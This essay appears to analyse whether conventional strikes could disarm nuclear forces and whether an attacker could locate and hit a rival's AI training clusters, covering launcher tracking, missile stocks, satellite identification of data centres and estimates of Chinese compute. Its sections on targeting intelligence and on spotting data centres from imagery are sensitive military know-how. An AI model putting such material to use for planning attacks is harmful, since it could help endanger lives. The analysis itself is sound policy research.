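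An attacker might try to trap the missiles by collapsing the tunnel entrances. Zhao takes this idea seriously because clearing the debris could take a long time, but Chinese reports describe many spare entrances, and he also mentions dummy ones. In *Strategic Conventional Counterforce*, a set of slides from SOAS University of London, Plesch and Galileo are much more alarmed than Zhao about Chinese and Russian vulnerability, but they use his numbers for the tunnels and concede that the chance of success is "questionable". They leave open whether blocking the exits would be enough.

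A mobile launcher on the road has no such protection, and destroying one is easy compared with locating it. Zhao assumes that 30 psi of overpressure would severely damage a launcher, which gives most American precision weapons a lethal radius of 13 metres or more. With GPS working and the launcher's position known, every weapon he considers has a better than 70% chance of success with one shot, and three shots bring the chance close to 100%. Without GPS, the chance for one common type of bomb against a stationary launcher drops from 98% to 15%, and six of them have only a 61% chance. If the launcher is driving at 30 miles per hour and the weapon stops receiving updates 30 seconds before impact, the launcher can be 400 metres from its last reported position when the weapon lands.

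China's bombers were the easiest targets in Zhao's study because they stood on open airfields without hardened shelters. Their bombs may be stored separately underground, but an attacker that had destroyed the aircraft would have little need to hit them. China's submarines could hide in tunnels that open into the sea. These tunnels are shallower than the missile tunnels, perhaps tens of metres below the surface, and the largest bombs might reach them. But an attacker could not be sure that a submarine was inside, because submarines may be able to leave underwater unseen.

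Zhao concludes that a conventional strike on China's nuclear forces is "practically unachievable with high confidence". His evidence is strong for weapons in deep tunnels, because no plausible improvement in accuracy or explosives would close a gap of hundreds of metres. But a missile must leave its tunnel to be launched, and China now keeps part of its force in silos, where Snyder's calculation applies instead.

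### Faster missiles

The Tomahawk and the JASSM fly slower than sound. The United States has considered putting conventional warheads on much faster missiles, including ICBMs. *Strategy in the New Missile Age*, an article in the journal Security Studies, predicts that conventional ICBMs will matter against many kinds of targets but add little to nuclear counterforce.

Zhao reaches a similar conclusion about the fast weapons under study in 2011. They would have reached their targets in tens of minutes, or two hours at most, with an accuracy of 3 to 5 metres, but carried no more explosive than existing aircraft could. Their speed would hardly help against tunnels. Zhao calculates that even a weapon made of a hypothetical material that could survive an impact at 3 kilometres per second would penetrate no more than 30 metres of hard rock.

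Speed also interferes with guidance. Above about 4.6 kilometres per second, the hot gas around a re-entering warhead can block GPS signals, so designers have to slow the warhead down to make it precise. Warheads that glide for part of the way are one solution, but Snyder notes that the intercontinental gliders the United States once planned would have carried only 68 to 91 kilograms of explosive, while a Tomahawk carries about 450. With so little explosive, they would probably have had to hit the silo itself.

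Fast missiles would be most useful against an exposed launcher that is about to move or fire. But the country under attack may mistake a conventional warhead on a long-range ballistic missile for a nuclear one, a risk that cruise missiles largely avoid. Plesch and Galileo list this confusion among the objections to an American plan to put conventional warheads on Trident submarine missiles.

### Warning and launch before impact

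The kill-probability formula counts a destroyed silo as a success even if the missile has already been launched. Snyder puts the Tomahawk's range at 1,600 kilometres. The Tomahawk is subsonic, so it would need at least an hour and a quarter to fly that far. The United States or Russia could launch its high-alert ICBMs long before then if it detected the cruise missiles early.

Much therefore depends on detection, and the published evidence on it is thin. Snyder says that American cruise missiles may be impossible to detect reliably. If he is right, a slow cruise missile could give less warning than a ballistic missile that satellites detect at launch. But he considers a surprise attack in peacetime far less likely than one during a growing conventional war, when the defender would be watching closely and the number of missiles needed would make them easier to detect. Plesch and Galileo state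 flatly that Chinese and Russian early warning is weak, but their slides offer no evidence.

Distance also makes some silos harder to attack. Plesch and Galileo found that the most remote Russian and Chinese silos are 2,300 to 2,400 kilometres from the nearest suitable waters, which is beyond the range Snyder gives for a Tomahawk. The longest-range JASSM flies about 1,900 kilometres, so aircraft would have to carry missiles closer, where the defender is more likely to detect them.

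Warning alone might not save most Chinese missiles, because crews would first have to fit them with warheads from storage and might not finish within an hour. But the crews would have started earlier if a crisis had already put the force on alert, and attacks on China's data centres might well do that.

The attacker also has to hit everything at nearly the same time. Snyder's and Zhao's probabilities each describe a single target and don't account for when the weapon arrives. In a real attack, the first explosion would warn every other base. If the defender needs 15 minutes from that explosion to confirm what has happened, decide and launch, all the remaining missiles would have to arrive within those 15 minutes, after flights of an hour or more from scattered ships and aircraft. Silos hit later may already be empty. Sending extra missiles to improve the odds at each silo makes this harder,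 because more of them have to arrive on time.

There is no known published estimate of how likely an attacker would be to manage this. Multiplying Snyder's percentages across an entire arsenal assumes either complete surprise or a defender that chooses to wait. Some governments might wait because launching on a false alarm would be catastrophic, but the attacker would then be relying on their restraint.

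### How many missiles are left

The war with Iran in 2026 used up a large share of the American missiles in Snyder's calculation. Small Wars Journal's *Part 2* (2026), which summarises work by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that the United States had more than 3,100 Tomahawks before the war and fired more than 1,000 of them in a 39-day air campaign. CSIS's *Six Reasons Why the United States Is Low on Munitions* puts the losses at about a third of the initial stock for both the Tomahawk and the JASSM.

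Plesch and Galileo give a different figure for the stock, about 4,500 Tomahawks. The New Republic's *Fresh Panic as Pentagon Depletes Missile Stockpile in Iran War* reports that administration sources told Reuters nearly half the Tomahawks were gone, while the White House denied any shortage. If the CSIS figure for the original stock is right, between 1,600 and 2,100 remain.

Two missiles for each of 300 silos would take 600 Tomahawks, so the United States could in theory still attempt such a strike. Four for each would take 1,200, more than half of the stock. The United States would also need these missiles for other targets in any war with China, and CSIS counts the Tomahawk among the weapons that a conflict in the western Pacific would require. Some of the stock may not suit the task. Snyder assumes a ground-penetrating warhead, and one of his sources for it is a 2020 report that the manufacturer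 was about to begin full-scale development of a penetrating Tomahawk.

The missiles cost about $2.6 million each, so 600 would cost roughly $1.6 billion, which a government prepared to fight a nuclear power could afford. Replacing them quickly is harder. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that Tomahawk stocks will need three years or more to return to their prewar level, while JASSM stocks will need several months to a year. The delay is largely due to small past orders. TWZ's *Severity of America's Depleted Advanced Weapons Stockpiles Detailed in New Report* reports that the United States bought an average of 86 Tomahawks a year over the past decade and that recent output has been below 200 a year. At that rate, replacing 1,000 would take more than five years. Raytheon, the manufacturer, wants to make over 1,000 a year, which would remove the bottleneck if it succeeds.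 Renewed fighting would worsen the shortage, and Park (2026), in *Munition Inventories*, describes a few types of munition as critically short while President Trump considers resuming the war.

A conventional attack on American launchers would be even harder. Russia has fired many of its precision missiles at Ukraine, and Snyder doubts that either Russia or China has enough suitable missiles, or enough ships and aircraft to launch them, to threaten the whole American ICBM force, though he expects that both eventually will.

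## Can the launchers be found?

Snyder's and Zhao's kill probabilities apply to targets whose position the attacker already knows, such as silos, but not to submarines at sea or missiles on trucks. If an attacker destroyed every Russian silo and bomber, Russia would still have 198 mobile ICBM launchers and about 11 available missile submarines, by Kristensen and Korda's estimates. The success of a disarming strike depends mostly on destroying these forces, which the attacker must find first, even with missiles accurate to three metres.

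To do that, the attacker needs targeting intelligence, which is knowledge, current enough to act on, of what a target is, where it is and whether an attack has destroyed it. Many nuclear strategists believe that no government can get this for a large mobile force. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (Long and Green, 2015) argues that these strategists are too confident, because American intelligence was much better at finding Soviet submarines and mobile missiles than outsiders realised.

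### From detection to confirmation

An attacker has to detect an object, identify it as a launcher, track it, hit it before it moves away, and confirm the result. Detection fails if no sensor covers the area while the launcher is in the open. Lalwani told 80,000 Hours that crews can hide launchers under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, and move them in short bursts at night or under heavy cloud.

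Launchers are hard to identify because other heavy vehicles far outnumber them. In a hypothetical country with 200 launchers and 200,000 other heavy vehicles, an image-recognition system might spot 99% of the launchers and mistake only one in a thousand of the other vehicles for a launcher. It would then flag 198 launchers and 200 other vehicles, so an attacker who fired one missile at each flagged vehicle would aim about half of the missiles at the wrong vehicles.

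The attacker then has to keep track of each launcher until a weapon arrives. While a Tomahawk flies its full range, a launcher driving at 30 miles per hour can cover about 60 kilometres. Sensors would have to keep it in view, and the missile would have to receive updates in flight. Afterwards the attacker has to check what it hit, because a burning decoy can look much like a burning launcher. If it can't tell them apart, it must fire again or accept not knowing how many missiles its opponent has left.

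To destroy a launcher, an attacker must detect, identify, track and strike it. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the attacker destroys about 81% of the launchers, and about 37 of Russia's 198 survive. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, about eight survive.

Nuclear weapons make the task easier because the attacker doesn't need to know a launcher's exact position. If sensors lost a launcher ten minutes ago while it was driving along a road at 30 miles per hour, it could now be anywhere on a 16-kilometre stretch of that road. With Zhao's lethal radius of 13 metres, one conventional weapon covers 26 metres of road, so an attacker would need about 600 to cover the whole stretch. The blast from a 100-kiloton nuclear weapon reaches roughly 60 times as far as a Tomahawk's, so about ten would be enough. Much of the published case for destroying mobile missiles assumes that the attacker will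 use nuclear weapons, and it is weaker for conventional ones.

### How the United States tracked Soviet forces

The United States was most successful at tracking Soviet submarines in the late 1960s and early 1970s. Soviet submarine missiles then had a short range, so most of the submarines carrying them had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom to come within range of the United States. The US Navy listened for them with SOSUS, a network of microphones on the seabed. Long and Green explain that SOSUS exploited a layer of deep water in which sound can travel hundreds of miles with little loss. It gave a rough position, which aircraft and quiet attack submarines then narrowed down. An attack submarine could follow its target for an entire patrol. In 1970 alone, American submarines collided at least three times with Soviet submarines they were following.

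The Soviet Union responded with longer-range missiles, which from the 1970s let its Delta-class submarines hit the United States from waters close to home. There, the Soviet navy could protect them, and the sea was too shallow for the deep sound layer to help the Americans detect them. American submarines could still try to follow the Deltas out of port. The U.S. Navy also towed long lines of microphones behind ships and reportedly tapped Soviet naval cables in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. Admiral David Jeremiah, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s, later said that the Navy knew where each Soviet submarine was and had attack submarines trailing those at sea.

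Jeremiah was describing his own service's success, and no war ever tested his claim. Long and Green say only that many in the Navy felt able to target "a substantial portion" of the Soviet missile submarines, and take no position on whether an American first strike would have worked. Geography and noisy Soviet submarines also helped the Navy. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who also wrote the AI Frontiers article on deterrence, says he thinks the United States has probably lost this ability. He quotes a retired Navy intelligence officer who said in 2018 that Chinese missile submarines were not loud enough for the Navy to be highly certain of finding them when a crisis began. Russian submarines are generally quieter than Chinese ones.

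The evidence on mobile missiles is thinner. The Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a truck-mounted ICBM, in 1985. That July a presidential directive ordered an urgent programme to attack such targets. According to a declassified history by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the programme was meant to make it possible to destroy at least 50 to 75% of the force. If the United States met that standard for damage limitation against Russia's 198 mobile launchers today, between 50 and 99 would survive.

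Long and Green describe how the search could have worked. An SS-25 weighed more than 100 tons and travelled with a command vehicle, a fuel tanker, a supply vehicle and guards, and any of them might use radios. Satellites alone could locate a radio only to within several kilometres. But if analysts had learned over time which launch site a code name referred to, a single report from the crew using that name would reveal its position. Maps narrowed the search further, since few roads could bear the vehicle. The United States also began developing a stealthy drone to watch launchers continuously, but cancelled it when the Cold War ended.

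How well any of this worked is still secret. Long and Green cite a Russian officer who wrote, based on Western press reports, that intercepted signals had revealed the positions of Soviet missiles on trains. They also cite a historian's account of NSA intercepts and note that censors removed two pages about the effort from the NSA's history. The removal suggests that the NSA did something worth keeping secret, but it isn't evidence that the agency could have found most of the launchers in a war.

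The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press are also optimistic about counterforce. Long and Green summarise them as arguing that accurate American missiles and the low readiness of Russian and Chinese forces gave the United States very good odds in a first strike. In 2017 they added that better acoustic sensors, data analysis and underwater drones would favour the side hunting submarines. Pimpale, who shares much of their outlook, notes that they did not examine these technologies in depth and that their 2006 study made several optimistic assumptions. Their case also depends on nuclear warheads. Pimpale, drawing on their 2017 paper, says that a missile with a CEP of 50 metres could destroy a hardened silo with a five-kiloton warhead. Such a warhead is small for a nuclear weapon but has about 11,000 times the explosive power of a Tomahawk.

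### The Scud hunt and China's mobile missiles

Sceptics usually point to the 1991 Gulf War, when Iraq fired Scud missiles from mobile launchers. The United States flew about 1,500 sorties against the launchers without confirming that it had destroyed any.

Long and Green consider the Scud hunt a misleading precedent. Before the war, American intelligence had barely studied the Scud force and did not know its launch sites or hiding places. Iraqi crews received orders by landline or courier, so there were few radio messages to intercept. A Scud is easier to hide than an SS-25 because it weighs less than half as much, while China's DF-31A is about as heavy as the SS-25. American pilots also took fewer risks than they would have against missiles that could destroy American cities. The United States was not using fast nuclear missiles, for which a rough position might have been enough.

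The first of these points is persuasive. Long and Green note that when Israel attacked Hezbollah in 2006, it destroyed most of the group's longest-range rockets on the first day, although many smaller ones survived. But the last point counts against conventional counterforce, because an attacker using conventional weapons would need launcher positions as exact as those the pilots needed in 1991. A nuclear-armed state could also copy Iraq's use of couriers. Long and Green doubt it would, because its leaders could lose contact with their missiles and slow retaliation would give the attacker more time to search. A government that feared losing its missiles might still accept the delay.

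Sensors have improved since 1991. Long and Green point to the RQ-170, a stealthy American drone that flew over Pakistan and Iran undetected, though one crashed in Iran in 2011. They also describe ground sensors small enough to pass for rocks, and a system, first used in Iraq, that located phone calls as they happened by combining signals from the ground, aircraft and satellites. American commanders now have to worry about similar searches for their own launchers. *Countering Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance in the Pacific* (Wermeling 2026) treats it as an open question whether the conventional missile launchers of new US Army and Marine units could survive against the Chinese military.

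Analysts disagree about whether the United States could find China's launchers. The Chinese analyst Li Bin judged that radar satellites would give it an uncertain picture at best. Long and Green object that he left out intercepted signals, drones and ground sensors. But China may not need to be certain that its missiles would survive. In *Conventional Counterforce Dilemmas*, Bowers and Hiim (2021) cite Wu Riqiang's work on Chinese nuclear strategy and describe "first-strike uncertainty", in which a state deters an attacker by leaving it unsure whether it could prevent retaliation. They consider this less effective than a secure second-strike capability, but it is much easier to achieve. If the United States had an independent 95% chance of locating each of China's 132 mobile ICBM launchers, it would have only about a one in 900 chance of finding them all.

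An attacker could avoid much of the search by striking in peacetime. Pimpale says that Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons until a crisis, so an attacker could treat them almost like silos. The attacker would lose this advantage if it bombed data centres first, because the victim would have time to move its launchers out of their garrisons.

### South Korea's attempt

South Korea has no nuclear weapons, but it has built a conventional force to destroy North Korea's nuclear missiles. Bowers and Hiim interpret the strategy as insurance in case the United States abandons its ally. The strategy has three parts, two of which the government announced in 2012 and the third in 2016. "Kill Chain" would detect North Korean preparations for a launch and destroy the missiles first. A missile defence system would try to intercept any that North Korea still launched, and a plan for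 "massive punishment and retaliation" threatens North Korea's leaders. The government planned to spend about $28 billion on these capabilities between 2020 and 2024, compared with $7 billion in its plan for 2016 to 2020.

South Korean legislators have cited as many as 200 North Korean launchers and more than 1,000 missiles, most of them able to carry nuclear warheads. It would be very hard to tell which missiles carried them, so South Korea would probably have to destroy them all. North Korea has also dug thousands of hardened shelters. When Bowers and Hiim wrote, South Korea could not watch all of North Korea around the clock and was relying on radar satellites planned for 2023 to 2025 to close the gaps.

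South Korea originally planned to destroy a launcher within 30 minutes of detecting launch preparations. By 2018 an American general had said that North Korea could launch in about 12 minutes, so a force that needed the full 30 would arrive about 18 minutes too late.

Bowers and Hiim also doubt that South Korea could fire enough weapons at once. It has 59 F-15K fighters, each able to carry two Taurus cruise missiles. At American readiness rates, about 43 would be available, so the first strike would have about 86 Taurus missiles. A South Korean broadcaster reported that the country aims to have more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, which might destroy 70% of North Korea's missiles and long-range artillery within 24 hours. If they destroyed 70% of 200 launchers, 60 would remain, and their crews would have had up to a day to fire.

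South Korea faces these problems even though North Korea is a small country to search. China is about 80 times as large and has far better air defences. But the United States has many more sensors and missiles than South Korea, so the comparison cannot be used to estimate the success rate of an American attack.

Bowers and Hiim think the strategy may have some value, because even a remote possibility of being disarmed might deter North Korea from threatening nuclear use. But the same possibility could lead it to fire first in a crisis, or to let local commanders launch if they lost contact with the leadership. It also gives North Korea a reason to build more missiles, which costs less than building the means to find and destroy them.

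Lee and Ham (2021), two South Korean officers who have worked on deterrence policy, dispute that the buildup is destabilizing in *South Korea’s Conventional Forces Buildup*. They argue that their country has no reason to strike without consulting Washington, and that the prospect of nuclear retaliation would discourage it from striking rashly. Without strong conventional forces, they say, North Korea might use nuclear threats to protect smaller attacks that the United States would not answer with nuclear weapons. They would rather trade South Korea's conventional capabilities for cuts in North Korea's forces than give up those capabilities in advance.

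Lee and Ham say little about how to find the missiles. They think the allies might detect preparations and strike while the missiles were leaving their tunnels, partly because only Kim Jong Un can order a nuclear attack. This could work against some missiles, but they do not estimate how many. They also assume American help, while Bowers and Hiim ask what South Korea could do alone. Their article therefore responds better to concerns about the strategy's dangers than to doubts that it would work.

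North Korea has since made the task harder. In August 2024 it held a ceremony to deliver 250 nuclear-capable launchers to its front-line units. If the earlier figure of 200 was right and all of these were additional, the number of launchers more than doubled. The ceremony doesn't prove that every launcher has a missile, but an attacker would have to assume that any of them might. North Korea's 2022 nuclear law also provides for an automatic nuclear strike if an attack endangers the command system. Bowers and Hiim (2024), in *Lousy Deterrence Options on the Korean Peninsula*, think South Korea may have had some chance of success when North Korea had a few liquid-fuelled missiles that took a long time to prepare. But they now call conventional counterforce there "almost impossible to operationalize", though they accept that the weapons might limit damage and would be valuable in a conventional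 war.

### What advanced AI might change

North Korea could add launchers faster than South Korea could add the means to destroy them, because launchers are cheaper. In AI Frontiers, Pimpale predicts that by the mid-2030s a country well ahead in AI could reverse this advantage by using AI to cut the cost of developing and manufacturing its military equipment by a factor of ten.

He considers launchers easier to find than submarines. Radar satellites can see trucks at night and through cloud, but Pimpale says they currently pass over a given area only about every half hour, so crews can move in the gaps. A large enough network would leave no gaps. The United States plans to launch the first satellites for one in 2028, and Pimpale thinks it could build the network without any AI advantage. AI would help more with combining the images and with developing new sensors to overcome attempts to hide.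 His longer post works through the moves each side might make:

| What the attacker could use | What it could detect | What the defender could do |
|---|---|---|
| Radar satellites | Trucks in the open, at night or under cloud | Cover roads with metal mesh, use mountain valleys, jam the radar, build decoys |
| Optical satellites | Launchers in deep valleys or under plain mesh, in clear daylight | Add opaque fabric to the mesh, build decoys |
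| Lasers that detect exhaust gases | Running engines under mesh and fabric | Seal the tunnels, use electric launchers, run other trucks inside |
| Hidden ground sensors | Vehicles in opaque or sealed tunnels | Search the route and close it to outsiders |

The defender could put up mesh and fabric within months, and Ukraine already has mesh tunnels against drones. Sealed or electrified tunnels would cost much more. Pimpale points out that building them would turn a cheap mobile force into an expensive fixed one, similar to the shelter networks that the United States considered and abandoned for its MX missile in the 1980s. He concedes that many launchers could plausibly survive in such tunnels. In his scenario, the attacker therefore does best to develop its sensors secretly and strike before the defender has finished hiding its launchers.

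Pimpale proposes finding submarines with a combination of technologies and expects no single breakthrough. Satellites would look for wakes, lasers might detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and underwater drones would follow submarines once satellites had found them. If AI removed most of the delays in design and production, he thinks an attacker might locate enough submarines within two to four years. The defender would need five to seven years to build new ones, even with AI doing most of the design work.

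In the 80,000 Hours interview, Winter-Levy doubts that all this would work at sea. Seawater blocks most signals that sensors use elsewhere, and underwater drones have limited endurance and can't communicate covertly over long distances. The defender could sabotage sensors or play recordings of submarines underwater to create false targets. Russia and China could also use undersea sensors to protect their own submarines near home. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable retaliatory forces for at least another 20 years. Pimpale accepts that Stefanick may be right about the technology in general, but thinks AI could put one side many years ahead of the other.

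Winter-Levy is more worried about mobile launchers. Governments have many images of them, and AI is good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to pick them out of satellite data. He thinks AI could greatly reduce the area an attacker has to search. In most of the unclassified models, though, the attacker then bombards that area with nuclear warheads, which an attacker using conventional weapons could not do.

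Lalwani adds that a defender could shoot down satellites in a crisis and move its launchers through the gaps in coverage. It would not need AI as good as the attacker's to do this or to build decoys. If China built four convincing decoys for each of its 132 mobile ICBM launchers, an attacker would face 660 vehicles. Firing three missiles at each would take 1,980, about as many Tomahawks as the United States probably has left.

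A defender can also build more real launchers. The United States, China and Russia are all spending much more on finding mobile missiles, according to FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), and larger nuclear arsenals are one way to offset better tracking. Pimpale agrees that a buildup would work at first, but thinks it would fail later if the attacker's AI made each new launcher cheaper to destroy than to build.

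His case therefore depends on a large and lasting lead. He estimates that turning a sufficient lead into the ability to disarm a rival would take two to five years, but he puts the current American lead over China at about seven months. He thinks the gap could widen as AI speeds up AI research and governments guard their secrets more closely. But he admits that AI can't speed up physical experiments indefinitely and that much manufacturing knowledge is hard to automate. If the rival's AI stays only a few months behind, it can make hiding easier almost as soon as the attacker's AI makes searching easier.

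### The state with the motive and the state with the means

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state that has fallen behind in AI to sabotage the leader's projects, so the lagging state would have the stronger motive to bomb training clusters. But Pimpale's method of disarming an opponent would be available mainly to the leader, which would have a better chance of finding its rival's nuclear forces.

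China would face this problem if it fell behind the United States. It would have to find American submarines spread across the deep ocean, though not mobile ICBM launchers, since the United States has none. Pimpale says finding the submarines would require heavy investment in satellites that can search the whole world. China would be trying to build that network with worse AI than the United States had.

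A leading state might still use counterforce to protect an attack on a rival that was catching up. But its lead would already have to be large, and if that lead was secure, it would have less need to destroy the rival's data centres. A lagging state that wanted to act in time would have to look for submarines and launchers with the sensors it already had rather than wait for better ones. In AI Frontiers, Pimpale warns that attempts to slow the leader work only if they come early, because after that the leader will already have trained the AI systems it needs.

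## What an attacker would need to know about training clusters and chip supply

An early strike on a rival's AI project would probably delay it most, but that is also when there is least evidence of what the project will produce. An attacker would have to know where the rival's compute is, which part of it is running the important work and when, and afterwards whether the strike stopped that work. A data centre is much easier to find than a mobile launcher, but learning what its chips are doing is harder than finding it, and satellites help little.

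### What satellites and permits show

Epoch AI, a research institute, tracks AI data centres using satellite images, permits and company statements. Its database covers 99 sites, mostly in the United States, whose computing equipment can draw a combined 15.7 gigawatts. Cooling and other loads bring the total to 20.4 gigawatts, nearly twice New York City's peak demand.

According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, three features together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory in a satellite image: cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation. The cooling equipment is the most useful. Analysts count the units and their fans, estimate how much heat they can remove, and use that to estimate how much electricity the computers use. Dividing this by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and network,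 gives the number of chips. For example, a hypothetical site whose computers use 500 megawatts would hold about 250,000 chips if each needed 2 kilowatts. If the analysts don't know the type of chip, they infer it from what the owner was buying at the time.

These estimates are rough. The same cooling equipment can remove from half to twice as much heat as the model predicts, depending on how operators run it. Epoch has not seen errors that large in practice, and thinks about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. But its analysts once mistook one type of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a building far too small to use that much.

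Construction is also easy to see. Free low-resolution images show when builders clear the land and put on the roofs, and the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. An attacker would normally have months of notice before a large site opened. It would have to keep updating its estimates, because the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a year-old estimate of the largest site's capacity would be too low by a factor of about 3.3.

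Epoch estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% confidence range of 30% to 79%. The rest isn't necessarily hidden, since Epoch concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later. An intelligence agency could supplement Epoch's sources with intercepted communications and informants.

However, Epoch usually learns of a site from a company announcement, a news report or another database before studying the images, and an attacker might not have such leads. Its success with announced sites is weak evidence that anyone could find a site whose owner wanted to hide it. There is little published work on finding hidden sites. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis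 sells its own satellite-based model to companies instead of publishing it.

### Which site matters, and when

Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell who is using a building, even with a perfect analysis of it. Most leading AI developers do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. They rent them from cloud companies, often under secret agreements. Epoch AI also finds that the top AI companies do not use much of the world's AI compute, so many large sites would be unrelated to the project an attacker feared.

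A site's size does not show its purpose either. TechNode (2026) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre that may eventually draw about a gigawatt. DeepSeek reportedly intends to use the chips for inference (running finished models for users) and has no current plans to train on them. From above, a data centre serving users may look the same as one training a model, and the owner could switch the chips from one task to the other without altering the building.

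Poor intelligence can make an attack larger as well as less reliable. Suppose an attacker knows of ten campuses that could house a rival's most important project and thinks there is a 60% chance that it is at one in particular. A strike on that campus alone would have a 40% chance of missing the project. Hitting all ten would remove most of that risk but turn a limited act of sabotage into a large-scale attack on the rival's territory.

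Timing is hard to judge for similar reasons. A cluster may train a model for weeks or months, then sit idle or switch to serving users. Thermal images can help show that a site is operating, but chips give off heat both when training a model and when serving users.

An attacker might not be able to find the decisive work by looking for one large training run. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that the most plausible route to AI dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Such a project would presumably involve running many experiments and many copies of a model, which could look much like an ordinary commercial service from outside.

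An attacker also can't see improvements in training methods. If a developer finds a way to train an equally capable model with half the compute, an attacker who only counts chips will underestimate the developer's effective compute by a factor of two. The discovery might exist only in a few files and in the heads of the people who made it.

### Copies, split training runs and hidden sites

The trained model is also easy to move. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which fits on a single commercial storage drive. Developers save copies during training so that they don't lose all their work if hardware fails. If they keep one of these copies elsewhere, they can resume training wherever they have enough chips.

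Developers can also spread training itself over several sites, but the chips then have to combine their results over long distances. Sending the 2 terabytes between sites over a link that carries one terabit per second takes 16 seconds. If each training step took 10 seconds and the sites exchanged results after every step, they would spend most of their time waiting. If each site instead trained its own copy of the model for 100 steps between exchanges, the wait would add less than 2%. The copies diverge between exchanges, however, which can make the training less effective.

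Google said in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres, so training this way is practical at least for a company with very fast private links. Introl's *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer* describes a Chinese test network that links 40 cities and whose operators claim 98% of the efficiency of a single data centre. That claim deserves more caution, because the operators reported the figure themselves and Introl sells data-centre services. It also does not show that anyone has trained a leading model on such a network.

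A government could also try to put a cluster underground or disguise it, but the heat would make this difficult. Removing one gigawatt of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes about 24 cubic metres of water per second, the flow of a small river. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily, and this seems right for a gigawatt campus.

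Smaller sites may be harder to find. A 50-megawatt site needs a twentieth of the water that a gigawatt campus does, and Epoch says there are many AI data centres below 100 megawatts, which it may miss. One common design has no obvious fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of AI chips, though Epoch expects it to become less practical as chips use more power. Twenty 50-megawatt sites could together match a gigawatt campus, but they would need fast links between them, more staff and more equipment shipments, all of which would give a spy more to find. There is no public test of how well a government could hide such a project, so confident claims either way go beyond the evidence.

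### China's share of the world's compute

American data centres are fairly easy to study because local governments publish permits and companies advertise their plans. Chinese data centres are harder to study. Hanso (2025) reports that China had 633 large and very large data centres in 2023, most of which were presumably not training advanced AI. Export controls on American chips also give Chinese buyers a reason to conceal what they have, and Chinese firms use an unknown amount of compute in other countries.

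In ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria tries to count every chip available to China. He measures them in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do as many operations per second.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100 equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled into China | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
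| Made by Chinese firms | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

Epoch estimates that the leading chip designers have sold the equivalent of 20 million H100s worldwide. China's 2.8 million would be about 14% of that. Zakaria's lower and upper totals for China would make the share 9% or 24%.

His overall range runs from the sum of the four rows' low ends to the sum of their high ends. If the errors in the rows are independent, this overstates the uncertainty, because all four estimates are unlikely to be far too low or far too high at once. But he describes the rows for smuggled and rented chips as highly uncertain, and their ranges may themselves be too narrow.

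The relevant figure for someone assessing a strike on Chinese territory is the compute inside China, which would be only about 1.8 million H100 equivalents, or 9% of the world total. The 14% figure is higher because it includes compute that Chinese firms rent abroad, which makes up more than a third of it. By comparison, the Institute for Progress says that roughly 75% of the world's AI compute is in the United States.

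The estimate of smuggled chips depends on investigations that expose only some of the trade. Zakaria raised his median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 when prosecutors accused executives at the server maker Supermicro of a $2.6 billion smuggling plot. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 smuggled through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Using that median would put the amount inside China at about 2 million. Trade records are another clue. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

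Even less is public about rented chips. Zakaria asked the four main American cloud companies how much of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that it could be anywhere from 670,000 to 9 million H100 equivalents. Added to the 1.8 million inside China, this would give China access to between 12% and 54% of the world total. The range is so wide because people outside the cloud companies can rule out very little. The upper figure is the most that Chinese firms could be using after American developers take their share, so it isn't evidence that China has half of the world's compute.

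Zakaria thinks Chinese firms probably cannot use this rented compute for large-scale training because signals take too long to travel. A reader commented on the article that distance should not prevent training, and that Chinese rules on exporting data are a likelier obstacle. The reader has the better argument about distance, because the chips in a rented cluster need fast links to one another, but the engineers who control them can be far away.

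ChinaTalk also published an estimate by Nick Corvino, based on the work China's AI systems do. He estimates that serving users would keep 237,000 H100s busy around the clock. Deployed chips are busy only about 55% of the time, so this requires 431,000. Adding 128,000 for training gives roughly 558,000. Corvino then assumes that only 20% of the chips China has bought are working at any moment, because many are in transit, waiting for installation or in reserve. Dividing by 20% gives 2.8 million, the same as Zakaria's figure.

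The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because Corvino's total depends on the share of chips he assumes were working. He chose 20% based on conversations and the range that others suggest. At 10%, his total would be 5.6 million, and at 30%, it would be 1.9 million. He acknowledges that both estimates could be wrong in ways that happen to match.

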